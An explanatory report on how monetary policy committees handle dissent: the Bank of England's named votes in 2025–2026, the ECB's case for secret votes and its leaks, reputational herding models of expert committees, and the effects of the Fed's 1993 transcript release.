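In one sense Bailey decided the rate, because he was the middle member, and majority voting picks the middle member's choice when members differ only over how high the rate should be. But he was in the middle because the other eight were evenly split around him, and any of the five in the majority could have reversed the result each time. The split dates from August 2025, before the Bank published any named paragraphs, so those paragraphs can't have caused it.

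### What the paragraphs showed about the other eight

The named reasons were most useful for seeing how firmly members held their positions. In the Bank of England's December *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025), Mann, who had voted to hold, called her decision "quite finely balanced". In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026), she wrote that the time for a cut had moved closer, while Breeden, who voted for one, called her decision finely balanced. By then at least three members were close to the line between holding and cutting, though the vote count was the same as in November.

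Readers could also see members using the same evidence to reach different conclusions. In the November paragraphs, Pill wrote that evidence in a staff analysis of changes in the labour market supported his concern that Britain's inflation had become more persistent. Ramsden cited the same analysis when he wrote that there was little evidence for such a risk. In February most members gave some weight to a staff study that found little sign of change in how workers and firms bargain over pay, but Pill said he drew different implications from it. This affects how far nine votes can be treated as nine opinions, because members shared evidence but did not simply copy the staff's conclusions.

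Economists still misjudged the vote counts. Most of those in a Reuters poll expected a 6 to 3 vote in November 2025. In February, after two rounds of members' paragraphs, the poll pointed to 7 to 2, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead*. Breeden and Ramsden had both written in December that the pace of cuts might need to slow or that they would want more evidence, which may have led economists to expect them to vote to hold rates. These errors don't show whether publishing votes and reasons improves forecasts of the rate itself.

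### The energy shock of 2026

War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and ended the debate over how fast to cut interest rates. The committee voted unanimously in March to hold rates. In April Pill alone voted for a rise, as ActionForex's *BoE Holds at 3.75% as Pill Dissent for Hike* reports, and in June Greene joined him.

In February, Mann was preparing readers for a cut. In June she voted to hold, but the minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) set her apart from the other six members who did so because she saw greater risks of higher inflation. A report carried by the Miami Herald identified her as the member closest to joining Pill and Greene, and in July she joined them in a 6 to 3 vote. Her paragraphs described her thinking accurately each time, but readers could not use them to predict how she would vote after a shock she had not foreseen.

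The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) records different reasons for the three July dissents. Greene argued that raising the rate and reversing course later would do less harm than acting too late. Mann pointed to the collapse of an agreement between the United States and Iran. Pill worried that workers and firms would gradually raise wages and prices to recover what they had lost. Among the six who voted to hold, Taylor still expected to resume cuts if the geopolitical uncertainty cleared.

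In September the same three members were again outvoted 6 to 3, as RTTNews' *Bank Of England Holds Rate Steady At 3.75%* (2026) reports. The count and the names were unchanged, but four of the six members who voted to hold now signalled that the case for tighter policy was building, according to ActionForex's *BoE Held Rates on 6-3 Vote* (2026). This is the clearest case in which readers could learn something from the reasons that they could not learn from the names.

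On 5 November 2026 all nine members voted for a rise, eight by a quarter point to 4% and Mann by a half point. The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* reports that economists in a Reuters poll had expected any dissent to come from someone who wanted to hold. The eight in the majority were less united than the count suggests. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) notes that the individual statements differed on what should happen next. Bailey told reporters that the rise was not the start of an inevitable long sequence, though another was likely unless the conflict ended. Pill, who also voted for a quarter point, wrote that one rise was unlikely to be enough and that more would probably be needed soon, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England raises Bank Rate to 4%* (2026).

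## Why does the European Central Bank not publish individual votes?

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, explains its decisions at length but does not publish how each member voted. Its main reason is that national governments choose most of its voters. Wim Duisenberg, the ECB's first President, said in 2002 that every member would defend the council's decisions "as if he had been 100% enthusiastic" about them, according to Bruegel's *The evolution of the ECB governing council's decision-making*. At the Bank of England, by contrast, a committee member who loses a vote can defend the losing view to MPs.

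### Twenty-seven members and 21 votes

The ECB's Governing Council consists of the six Executive Board members, whom European leaders appoint, and the governors of the euro area's 21 national central banks. Bulgaria's governor joined in January 2026. Only 21 of the 27 members have a vote in any month, under the scheme set out in the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014).

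| Group | Members | Votes each month |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Board | 6 | 6 |
| Governors of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands | 5 | 4 |
| Other national governors | 16 | 11 |

The governor of Germany's central bank therefore has no vote one month out of five, and the Bulgarian governor has none about five months out of sixteen. Governors without a vote still attend meetings and speak. Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026), in *A new member at the table*, suggest that the chance to argue may matter as much as the vote, because the council usually decides by consensus and votes formally only when necessary.

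The treaty's drafters seem to have expected more voting than has taken place. The treaty has 834 words on how votes should work, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. But the President often gauged opinion without counting votes. Mario Draghi, President from 2011 to 2019, said consensus meant that "everybody could either agree or not object", so members could disagree without saying so.

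Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, tried to reconstruct how the council took 330 decisions between December 1998 and June 2019, mostly from presidents' answers to journalists. It found one majority decision before the financial crisis, in June 2006, when some members wanted a larger rate rise. It found 18 under Draghi, when the council took about 15% of all its decisions by majority, but 56% of its decisions to change interest rates. Part of this increase may reflect more candid presidents, since Duisenberg rarely answered questions about voting. Bruegel could establish how the council decided on only two of 17 changes to the rules on what collateral banks may offer the ECB for loans.

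Since 2015 the ECB has also published accounts of its policy discussions. They attribute arguments to groups such as "a few members", a phrase investingLive quotes from one account.

### The argument for secrecy

The bank's case has four steps:

1. National governments appoint the governors, who hold 15 of the 21 votes.
2. If the ECB published names, outsiders would read each governor's vote as the vote of a country.
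3. Governments could then press their governor to vote differently, or refuse to reappoint one who didn't.
4. Governors would start voting for what suited their own country instead of the euro area.

Duisenberg made this argument before the euro existed, telling a German newspaper in June 1998 that a national representative whose vote became known would face "unpleasant questions with the aim of pressuring him in future votes". Otmar Issing, the ECB's first chief economist, wrote that autumn that publication would bring pressure from "local interests". Buiter (1999) quotes both in *Alice in Euroland* to attack them.

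Draghi gave a different reason. Central Banking's *Draghi defends ECB's voting opacity* quotes him as saying that, without a published record, members can support the committee's decision even if they "personally preferred a different course of action". This argument for a united front would apply equally to a committee with no national members.

The economists Hans Gersbach and Volker Hahn built a formal model of the argument about national pressure. In the model, governors want to keep their jobs, and governments want policy that suits their own countries. Suppose Spain is in recession while prices are rising too fast across the euro area. The euro area needs a higher interest rate, but the Spanish government wants a lower one. Spain's governor can vote for the rise without risking reappointment if votes are secret, but may be denied a second term if they are published. Gersbach and Hahn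 conclude that publishing votes makes policy react to regional shocks, while under secrecy it reacts only to shocks that affect the whole union.

The abstract of a 2005 version by Gersbach and Hahn states that publishing votes lowers welfare if governors personally gain little enough from staying in the job. If they gain a lot, secrecy works badly too, because governors care more about being reappointed than about good policy. Gersbach and Hahn also found in 2004 that publication may help a central bank whose members pursue different objectives, but *Should the individual voting records of central bankers be published?* describes this finding as reversed in a monetary union.

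They would prefer to remove the incentive. *Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union* (2009) recommends long terms that governments cannot renew and a union-wide body to appoint every member. In 2013 they wrote that if Europe appointed the whole council, it should reconsider whether to publish votes. They already supported publishing minutes without names.

### Buiter's reply

Issing claimed that the Maastricht Treaty ruled out publishing votes. Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, disputed this in a published attack on the ECB's rules. He pointed out that the treaty makes the council's "proceedings" confidential but lets it publish the "outcome" of its deliberations, and votes could count as part of the outcome. Ignazio Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, also reads the treaty as neither requiring nor forbidding publication.

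Buiter agreed that governments would put pressure on their governors, but he thought secrecy would make this easier. He predicted that, with seventeen members and their staff at the meeting, heads of government would know how everyone had voted "within five minutes", while the parliaments that are supposed to supervise governors would not. Economists call such information observable but not verifiable. A finance minister can find out how a governor voted and pressure them, but nobody outside can prove how they voted or make them explain it. According to Buiter's paper, the Belgian governor leaked voting records as early as February 1999, the euro's second month.

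In Gersbach and Hahn's model, secrecy protects governors only if governments can't see the votes. If Buiter is right, the ECB doesn't have that kind of secrecy. Withholding the votes from the public might still help a little. A minister who has heard privately how a governor voted can call to complain, but would find it harder to campaign publicly on a vote that the governor can deny.

Buiter also thought secrecy would strengthen the President, since other members could defend themselves only by briefing journalists. He wanted a public record of each member's judgment so that others could assess that member's competence. But he opposed attributing opinions in the minutes, because he thought members would then read out prepared statements and hold the real discussion elsewhere. The accounts the ECB has published since 2015 are close to the unattributed minutes he proposed.

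In *The Eurosystem*, a pamphlet published in June, Issing (1999) replied to Buiter that policymakers have to filter information and interpret it within a coherent framework before they present it. In November the council raised its rate by half a point, and Duisenberg was reluctant to admit that there had been a vote. According to Jones (1999) in European Voice, Issing himself told the French newspaper Les Echos days later that the council had been "very split" and that some members had wanted only a quarter point. Economists at banks immediately guessed that these were the German and Italian governors, whose countries' economies were growing slowly. As Issing had feared, outsiders interpreted the split by country, but they had no voting record to check their guess against.

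### Do governors vote for their own countries?

The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that no European body has a say in choosing the national governors who dominate the ECB's Governing Council. Angeloni (2020), in *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed?*, contrasts this with the Fed, where Washington has to approve the regional presidents.

There is also evidence for the second. *The ECB should keep a lid on dissent* (Financial Times, 2012) blames open disagreement for calls by some German politicians and academics to replace "one man, one vote" with votes based on nationality. Votes were not published when these calls and the guesses of November 1999 were made, so secrecy does not stop people from sorting members by country. Publishing named votes might encourage this sorting, or might correct it when a governor votes differently from what people expect of their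 country.

Far less is known about whether governments can make a governor change a vote. The main evidence comes from insiders, who disagree. Jörg Asmussen, then on the Executive Board, proposed in 2013 that the minutes should include "who voted for what and the reasoning behind that vote". Governors "should be able to withstand" pressure, he said in Irish Examiner's *ECB minutes should include members' votes*. He also expected publication to make the ECB explain its decisions in terms of its European mandate, which would discourage national arguments. Asmussen was less exposed to pressure than the governors, because Executive Board members cannot be reappointed. Issing, by then retired, called the idea "absurd", according to Central Banking's *Issing brands calls for detailed ECB minutes disclosure 'absurd'*.

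Ignazio Visco's view carries more weight because, as governor of the Bank of Italy, he was one of the people secrecy is meant to protect. He proposed that the council vote on important decisions and announce the results. Eichengreen, in *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*, endorses the idea and calls the worry about national pressure cynical. He argues that governors have not bent to public opinion to keep their jobs, and that a governor who merely obeyed a government would lose influence over colleagues. The argument is plausible, but he gives no data, and outsiders can't check it because the votes are not published.

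Some research finds that conditions at home affect governors' behaviour. Rieder and Gnan, in *The Not So Quiet Period*, used confidential data on how often council members broke the ban on public comment before meetings between 2008 and 2021. Members broke it more when inflation in their own constituency was further from the ECB's target, even after the researchers controlled for differences between members and for events that affected everyone. This is evidence about public comments, and votes could differ. Gildea found in 1992 that unemployment in a regional Fed president's district helped predict that president's vote.

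Neither result shows that governments are applying pressure. Governors know their own economies best and may generalise from them in good faith, in which case some home bias would exist whether or not votes were published. The argument for secrecy holds only if publication makes the bias worse. A direct test would compare the same council before and after it began publishing names, but the ECB has never made that change.

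### The quarrel of September 2019

In September 2019 Draghi pushed through a rate cut and a return to large-scale bond purchases. Several council members publicly criticised the decision, and the Dutch central bank issued a statement calling it "disproportionate to current economic conditions". Some members also leaked that the ECB's internal committees on legal affairs and monetary policy had advised against resuming purchases, according to OMFIF's *How the ECB can improve its communications*. News coverage therefore revealed much of what a published vote would have shown, but not how many members had objected.

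The dissenters seem to have been angry partly about the procedure. In MNI's *Publishing Rates Policy Votes May Heal ECB Wounds*, one official said that many governors felt "outsmarted and divided", and that this mattered more than differences between countries. Decisions may have passed without a formal count once a majority was clear. MNI's sources wanted formal votes but disagreed about what to publish. One preferred publishing only the numbers for and against. Another warned that the media would work out the names anyway. A third thought the ECB should publish the names too if the purpose was to stop members venting their anger in public.

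They also worried that formal votes would change how members behaved. Hawks might feel obliged to vote against every cut, and meetings might become more political.

### Leaks in place of dissents

In *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023) collected 368 newswire reports from between 2002 and 2021 that cited unnamed insiders on the euro area's monetary policy. That is about 18 a year, while the council held roughly eight to twelve policy meetings a year. Leaks were more common when the policy debate was more controversial. In the early years almost all of them came before meetings, but later many came afterwards, when they could influence only how people understood the decision.

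The researchers measured the effect using overnight indexed swaps, contracts whose prices reflect the interest rates investors expect. They tracked each contract from five minutes before a leak to thirty minutes after it and compared the movement with about 5,000 ordinary periods of the same length. Swap rates moved 60–95% more than normal around leaks, and 15–30% more than around public statements by named council members.

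The leaks tended to push short-term rates against their recent trend, and usually didn't bring them closer to what the council later decided. Leaks shortly after press conferences pushed rates in the opposite direction from the official announcement. Ehrmann and colleagues infer from these market movements that many leaks came from members with minority views. They did not identify the leakers, but a member who disagreed with the majority has an obvious motive to push markets away from its position.

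According to *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks*, a companion brief by Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), the leaks did not force the council into decisions, and statements by named members offset some of the leaks' effects.

A leak gives less information than a formal dissent. Readers don't learn who is speaking, how many members agree, or whether the speaker had a vote that month, and the speaker never has to defend the view. Central Banking reports that some former officials think publishing votes would reduce leaks. Ehrmann and colleagues studied only the euro area, so their data can't show whether it would. Leaks fell in 2020 and 2021, soon after Christine Lagarde succeeded Draghi, although the ECB still published no votes. Lagarde's more collegial style and the pandemic may both have contributed. Members still disagreed in public. In February 2022, by OMFIF's count, an average of one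 council member a day argued in the media for faster or slower tightening.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

When Lagarde launched a review of the ECB's strategy in 2020, Angeloni expected it to consider how the bank handles dissent. The ECB still did not publish votes after that review or after a shorter assessment in 2025. The ECB's *Account of the agenda item on the monetary policy strategy assessment* (2025) records a long discussion on 25 June of inflation risks and policy tools, but no discussion of publishing votes. In *How the ECB can stay in a 'good place'*, a paper for the European Parliament that November, Grünewald, Schoenmaker and Kramer (2025) proposed improving the bank's communication with more financial indicators, published scenarios and a clearer account of its secondary objectives, but did not propose publishing votes.

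The Governing Council could publish its votes whenever it chose, as Buiter noted in 1999. Angeloni, like Gersbach and Hahn, would first change who appoints the governors. If their argument is right, publication should wait for a reform that the council can't make itself.

The account of the June 2025 meeting shows what readers get in the meantime. Members generally agreed that the side effects of unconventional policies such as bond purchases had been "broadly contained". According to "a view", this was questionable for four reasons, including large losses at the euro area's central banks and the contribution of bond purchases to a rise of nearly 50% in house prices. The account details the objection and other members' replies, then records that the council approved the new strategy unanimously. It lists everyone who attended and marks those without a vote, but readers can't tell who made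 the objection or how many others shared it.

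## Why might experts hide disagreement when their reputations are at stake?

The European Central Bank keeps votes secret partly so that governments cannot punish their governors. Experts may also hide disagreement when nobody threatens them, because they want to look competent. Since 1990 economists have built several small mathematical models of this motive. In most of them, wanting to look competent can silence a dissenter, but the models differ on whether publishing names makes the problem worse.

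### Two experts and an observer

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, advise on a yes-or-no question. Each is able with probability 1/2. An able expert sees the right answer, and an expert who isn't able guesses and is right half the time. Neither knows whether they are able. An observer hears both opinions but cannot check the answer.

If Anna is able, Ben agrees with her whenever he is able too, and half the time when he is guessing, which makes 3/4 in all. If Anna is guessing, she matches Ben half the time, whichever kind he is. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that Anna is able:

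- if they agree: (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5
- if they disagree: (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The figures for Ben are the same. Disagreement hurts both their reputations, because the observer learns that at least one is guessing but not which one.

Suppose Anna and Ben disagree in private and have to decide what to tell the observer. If they claim to agree and the observer believes them, each has a reputation of 3/5. If the observer knows that they always claim to agree, the claim carries no information and each stays at 1/2, which is still better than the 1/3 each would have after admitting the disagreement. Neither has a reason to reveal it, because that would lower both their reputations.

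Pretending to agree doesn't make Anna and Ben look better on average. An honest pair would agree 5/8 of the time and end up at 3/5, and disagree 3/8 of the time and end up at 1/3, which averages to 1/2. The pretence protects them when they disagree, which is also when the observer would most like to know.

### Copying the first speaker

Economists trace this line of work to *Herd Behavior and Investment*, in which Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that a company manager may ignore good private information and copy another manager's investment. This is bad for society but makes sense for managers who worry about how the labour market rates them. Economists use the term reputational herding for agreeing with others, against one's own information, to look competent.

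In the model, one manager decides whether to invest, and another sees that choice before deciding. Each has a private signal about whether the investment will be profitable. Only able managers' signals are informative, and no manager knows whether they are able. The labour market later sees both choices and the profits. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because some events surprise all of them. Managers who choose differently therefore look less able, whether or not the investment is profitable, so the second manager copies the first.

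Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that managers herd even if their errors are independent, as long as their signals give them some information about their own ability. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required shared errors because they assumed that the signals gave no such information, which is true only for one particular starting belief about the investment.

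Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, are judging an investment that had a 55% chance of success before anyone studied it. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and each expert's opinion is right 3/4 of the time. Anna speaks first and says yes. Ben privately thinks no, but his opinion is as reliable as hers, so the two cancel and he puts the chance of success back at 55%. Success is still more likely than failure, so if he only wants to look able, he says yes too, even though he expects the investment to lose 0.35 on average.

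People also copy each other for reasons other than reputation. In models of statistical herding, which date from 1992, investors risk their own money and copy earlier investors because those investors' choices are evidence about the investment. If Ben were investing his own money, he would also take Anna's opinion into account, but he would refuse if he still expected a loss. An outsider who sees two yes votes can't tell whether Ben learned from Anna or was protecting his reputation.

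Members of a committee are in Ben's position when the chair speaks first, as Alan Greenspan did on the Federal Open Market Committee. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that if independent experts speak one after another for long enough, they will eventually start to herd, however likely success seemed at the start.

### Closing ranks after the decision

In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) model a committee whose members all speak at the same time, a rule that might be used to prevent copying. They find that members still hide their disagreements, and that a wish to look competent can change the decision itself. Their 2005 working paper sets out the model in detail.

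Suppose a committee of two must decide whether to adopt a project that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4. Without more information, the committee should reject it, because the expected loss is 1. If both members privately favour the project, the chance that it is good rises to 90% and the expected gain is 1.4. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the expected loss is still 1. The committee should therefore adopt the project only when both members favour it.

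The members care about both the project and their reputations. The public never learns how the project would have turned out, but it can draw conclusions from the committee's decision. If the committee decides as it should, adoption means that both members favoured the project, so each has a reputation of 3/5. Rejection could mean that they agreed the project was bad or that they disagreed, and averaging over the two possibilities gives each a reputation of 5/11, or about 0.45.

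So two members who disagree have a reason to adopt a project that they expect to lose money on. The temptation depends on how much they value being thought able rather than incompetent. Adoption moves a member's reputation 8/55 of the way from incompetent to able, so a member will accept an expected loss of 1 if moving the whole way is worth more than about 6.9. Suppose it is worth 10 to the member who cares less about reputation, whose vote decides the matter if adoption needs both votes. Then the committee adopts about 13% of the projects on which it is split. It can't adopt them all, because the public would then stop treating adoption as a sign of agreement.

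This bias favours whichever option needs more agreement, and it disappears if both need the same amount. If simple majority is the best rule for a committee of five, the committee can adopt a project by 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, and reject it by the same margins. The decision by itself then gives no information about the members' ability, so they have no reason to distort it. A committee choosing between two interest rates that look about equally good is probably close to this case.

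Whatever the size of the committee, once it has decided, members on both sides want the public to believe they were all in favour. Visser and Swank cite Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." They also cite Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who thought that young, career-minded presidents with families to feed tended to oppose the governors more moderately.

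Experts may hide disagreement even when the public will later learn the truth and could reward a dissenter who was right. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007), the public does learn the truth later, and the members still speak with one voice. For example, a third expert, Cara, might privately disagree with Anna and Ben. Each of the three is right 3/4 of the time, so a majority of two against one is also right 3/4 of the time. Anyone on record with the right answer will have a reputation of 2/3, and anyone on record with the wrong one will have a reputation of zero, because able experts are never wrong. If Cara sticks to her view, her expected reputation is 1/4 × 2/3, or 1/6. If she says that she agreed all along, and the public believes her, it is 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2.

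Publishing the debate can drive the real discussion into private. If Anna and Ben have to speak in public at the same moment, without having talked first, each does best to be honest. An expert who privately thinks yes should expect the other to think yes too, so honesty makes agreement more likely. The expected reputation is 1/2 for honesty and about 0.43 for saying the opposite of what they think. But the members would rather not risk disagreeing in public, and they can easily avoid the risk by meeting beforehand. Buiter feared that the real discussion would move elsewhere at the ECB, and Swank and colleagues expect the public meeting to turn into a show of support. Greenspan gave a similar warning when Congress pressed the Fed for a detailed record of its meetings.

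The wish to look able can also distort what members tell each other. Members who care most about their reputations have the strongest reason to exaggerate the case for a project that would make the committee look united. The others know this and discount what they say. Visser and Swank compare this with the support of President John F. Kennedy's advisers for the landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed the failure on advisers who kept their doubts to themselves and on CIA officials who easily brushed aside the doubts they heard. Those officials had developed the plan, so their reputations depended on it. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who attended the meetings, kept quiet partly because he feared looking presumptuous. The case illustrates Visser and Swank's model but doesn't test it, and a wish to please the president would explain the silence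 equally well.

### When only the decision is public

In Visser and Swank's model, members don't know whether they are able, and they talk before voting. Gilat Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, instead assumes that members know something about their own ability and cannot confer. She compares committees that publish each member's vote with committees that publish only the result.

If votes are secret, outsiders can judge each member only by the group's decision. Levy finds that members then lean towards the option that the voting rule already favours. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often than they would if votes were published. Committees that publish votes are therefore more likely to accept reforms.

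Secrecy makes blocking a reform less damaging to a member's reputation. Suppose, for example, that a reform needs the votes of all three members, and each is equally likely to vote for or against. If it fails, outsiders know that somebody opposed it but not who, and the chance that any particular member did is only 4/7. If outsiders also think it takes ability to see the reform's merits, a member who blocked it still gets part of the credit that belongs to supporters. That member would get none if the votes were published by name.

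With the right voting rule, a secretive committee may decide better than a transparent one, so Levy doesn't conclude that votes should always be public. In a companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, Levy (2007) warns that members who vote in public may start hiding their private views, which makes it harder for the committee to pool what they know.

### Seeing the advice or seeing the outcome

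Outsiders can judge experts by their recommendations or by how things turned out. In *The wrong kind of transparency*, Prat (2005) argues that letting outsiders see the recommendation can be harmful. He studies a single expert who works for someone else and wants to appear competent.

Suppose a hospital asks an adviser to choose between a standard treatment and a newer one for a group of patients. The standard treatment is better in 70% of such cases. The adviser, who is able with probability 1/2 as before, privately judges that the newer one is better this time. That judgment has a 56% chance of being right, so following it would give the patients better odds.

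The hospital's board sees the advice but not how the patients fare. An able adviser would recommend the standard treatment 70% of the time, and one who guesses would do so 50% of the time. The board should give an adviser who recommends the standard treatment a 58% chance of being able, and one who recommends the newer treatment a 38% chance. An adviser who wants to look able therefore recommends the standard treatment, and the board loses useful information. If the board could see whether the advice proved right, the adviser would do best by being right as often as possible, which means recommending the newer treatment.

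Prat calls this behaviour conformist and finds that it leads to worse decisions. It also makes it harder for the employer to tell able experts from the rest, because they all give the expected answer. Prat also finds that showing the advice and showing the outcome complement each other. In the hospital example, a board that sees both can check whether the advice was right, so the adviser no longer gains by giving the expected answer.

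Named votes let outsiders see how each member voted. By Prat's reasoning, this should do the most harm when outsiders can't learn for a long time, or ever, whether a vote was right. But his model has only one expert, so it leaves out what members learn from each other.

### A reputation for toughness

Members may want a reputation for something other than ability. Anne Sibert's *Monetary Policy Committees* (2003) deals with central bankers who want to be seen as tough on inflation, and with the difference between a member's own reputation and the committee's.

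In a larger committee, one member's vote is less likely to change the result. If nine members each choose between a high and a low interest rate, and eight of them vote at random, the ninth member's vote changes the result only when the others split 4 to 4, which happens about 27% of the time. If the committee publishes only its decision, a member who votes for the high rate to look tough usually doesn't change the decision, and shares the credit with the rest of the committee when they do. If it publishes how each member voted, the member gets credit for the vote at every meeting. Publishing votes by name should therefore lead members who want to look tough to vote for high rates more often.

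Committee members' wish to look tough on inflation can help if they would otherwise be tempted to let inflation rise before an election, but it does harm if they raise rates further than the economy needs. Hansen and McMahon found that new members of the Bank of England's committee seemed to choose higher rates to prove themselves, which suggests that the motive is real.

### Dissenting to stand out

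Experts who want a reputation for independence would rather show disagreement than present a united front. Visser and Swank acknowledge this limit to their model and give the example of an academic on an advisory committee who wants to show that their views differ from the majority's. They also mention members who represent a group, such as a division of a company, and want to prove that they voted as instructed. Both kinds of member gain from a recorded dissent even if they lose the vote, and Visser and Swank think this may explain some dissents at the Fed.

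An expert's incentive to dissent depends partly on how outsiders divide credit. In the earlier example, Cara thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Anna and Ben are right. Suppose outsiders eventually learn the answer and divide the credit equally among everyone who was right. If Cara joins the majority, she has a 3/4 chance of a one-third share, so her expected share is 1/4. If she dissents, she has a 1/4 chance of all the credit, so her expected share is the same. Any extra fame for being the only one who was right would make dissent the better choice for her reputation.

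Dissent becomes less attractive when the majority is larger. In the earlier example of a nine-member committee, an 8 to 1 majority is right about 94% of the time. The lone dissenter can expect about 6% of the credit, compared with about 10% for joining the majority. To gain from dissenting, a member would need a much larger prize for being right alone, or some reason to think that the others had all copied each other.

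If the truth will come out, members who know they are able are in a better position to dissent than Cara. This makes dissent look like a sign of ability, which gives less able members a reason to dissent too. If enough of them do, outsiders can no longer infer much from dissent.

A member's reputation may also matter. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models professional fund managers and finds conditions under which those with good reputations pay for their own information while those with poor reputations copy. If the same is true of committees, a dissent from an established member is more likely to reflect independent work. The fund managers' case also suggests a risk in disclosure, because requiring managers to reveal their portfolios more often makes those portfolios easier to copy.

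### What the models predict for named votes

| Model | What the member wants | What outsiders can see | Likely effect of publishing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharfstein and Stein | To look able | Choices, then profits | Later voters copy earlier ones |
| Visser and Swank | A good decision and to look able | The decision | Members vote alike and hide the split |
| Levy | To look able | The decision, or each vote | Members lean less towards the option that the voting rule favours |
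| Prat | To look able | The advice, the outcome, or both | Members give the expected answer, especially if outcomes stay hidden |
| Sibert's setting | To look tough on inflation | The decision, or each vote | More votes for high rates |

The predictions differ partly because members have different motives. Publishing names lets outsiders judge each member more closely, which strengthens any motive the member has to impress them. An official who hopes for promotion may therefore conform, while a professor with a secure job and a known position may dissent more. To predict the effect of publication, a body needs to know whom its members want to impress.

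The other difference is how much outsiders can check later. Visser and Swank note that reputational effects get stronger as more of the outcome depends on things that even an able expert could not have foreseen. Interest rate decisions are hard to judge because inflation two years later also reflects oil prices and wars, and nobody sees what would have happened at the other rate. Scientific panels' decisions are often even harder to judge. Visser and Swank quote the observation that medical panels exist precisely because there is no clear evidence about which treatment is best.

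If the truth never emerges, colleagues may be better able than the public to judge an expert. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) models this situation with members who must first gather their own information and who also have reputations among their peers. Colleagues hear each member's arguments even when the public gets a single text. A member who comes unprepared may therefore lose standing with colleagues, whether or not the committee publishes names.

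Most of the other models ignore this effort and assume that members already have their opinions. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) assumes that members must work for their information, and finds that they work harder under transparency, which makes correct decisions more likely. Named votes could then improve a committee's decisions even if some members conform, as long as the gain from extra preparation exceeds the loss from the opinions that conformists withhold.

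## Do committee members behave differently when they are named?

The models predict that publicity will make some committee members prepare harder and others hide their disagreements. To test this, researchers need a committee that changed what it published for reasons unrelated to its members' behavior. The best case is the Federal Open Market Committee in 1993. The change there was to the publication of members' words, since their votes were already public and attributed by name.

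### The transcripts of 1993

Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff later erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed and filed a nearly verbatim transcript. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), most members learned about the files on a conference call on 15 October 1993, between two hearings of the House Banking Committee. Henry B. Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it for more openness at the time. Greenspan was evasive with the House committee at first. He argued that members could not test half-formed ideas on each other if the public would soon read them, and he feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

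The Fed soon gave in and agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the rule to future meetings, but members had assumed since November 1993 that it would apply to them.

This comes close to an experiment because members neither wanted nor expected the change, so it was not a response to the quality of their debates. The archive also preserved what the same people had said when they thought no outsider would ever read it. Most committees that open their debates have no record of the earlier private ones. The remarks are published after a five-year delay, when traders have little use for them, so members who changed how they spoke were probably thinking about their reputations.

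There was no second committee to use as a control group, though, and other things changed at about the same time. The economy had been in recession in 1990 and 1991, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Four members had heard about the transcripts earlier in 1993. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections.

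### Did members object less?

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied what members said before they voted, because official dissents were too rare to be much use. They used Meade's record of the objections members voiced between 1989 and 1997, and found fewer after 1993. In an earlier version of the study, they found this drop in objections to both the interest rate and the "bias".

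Meade and Stasavage's explanation resembles the herding models, with Greenspan, who opened the policy discussion, as the first speaker. But they compared one period with another, and members may have had less to argue about in the mid-1990s than around a recession.

Hansen and colleagues compared members with each other at the same meetings, so that anything affecting all of them, such as a calmer economy, would cancel out. They expected newcomers to respond more to publicity than members who had worked in the Federal Reserve for twenty years, because newcomers still had to earn a reputation. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after.

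To measure several million words of speech, they also used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. Their model had 40 topics, such as fiscal policy, financial markets and economic risk. They used Meade's coding to identify which topics members dwelt on when objecting to Greenspan's proposal. From the topics of any later speech, they could then estimate how likely the speaker was to be going along with him.

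The study analysed the two main stages of the meetings separately. Members first took turns describing the economy, mostly from prepared remarks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. The table shows what changed after publication. A newcomer here is someone with twenty fewer years in the Fed than the colleague they are compared with.

| Measure | Change for members on average | Extra change for a newcomer |
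|---|---|---|
| **Discussion of the economy** | | |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
| Share of time on data topics | No clear change | +24% |
| **Discussion of policy** | | |
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear change |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of going along with Greenspan | No clear change | +3.5% |

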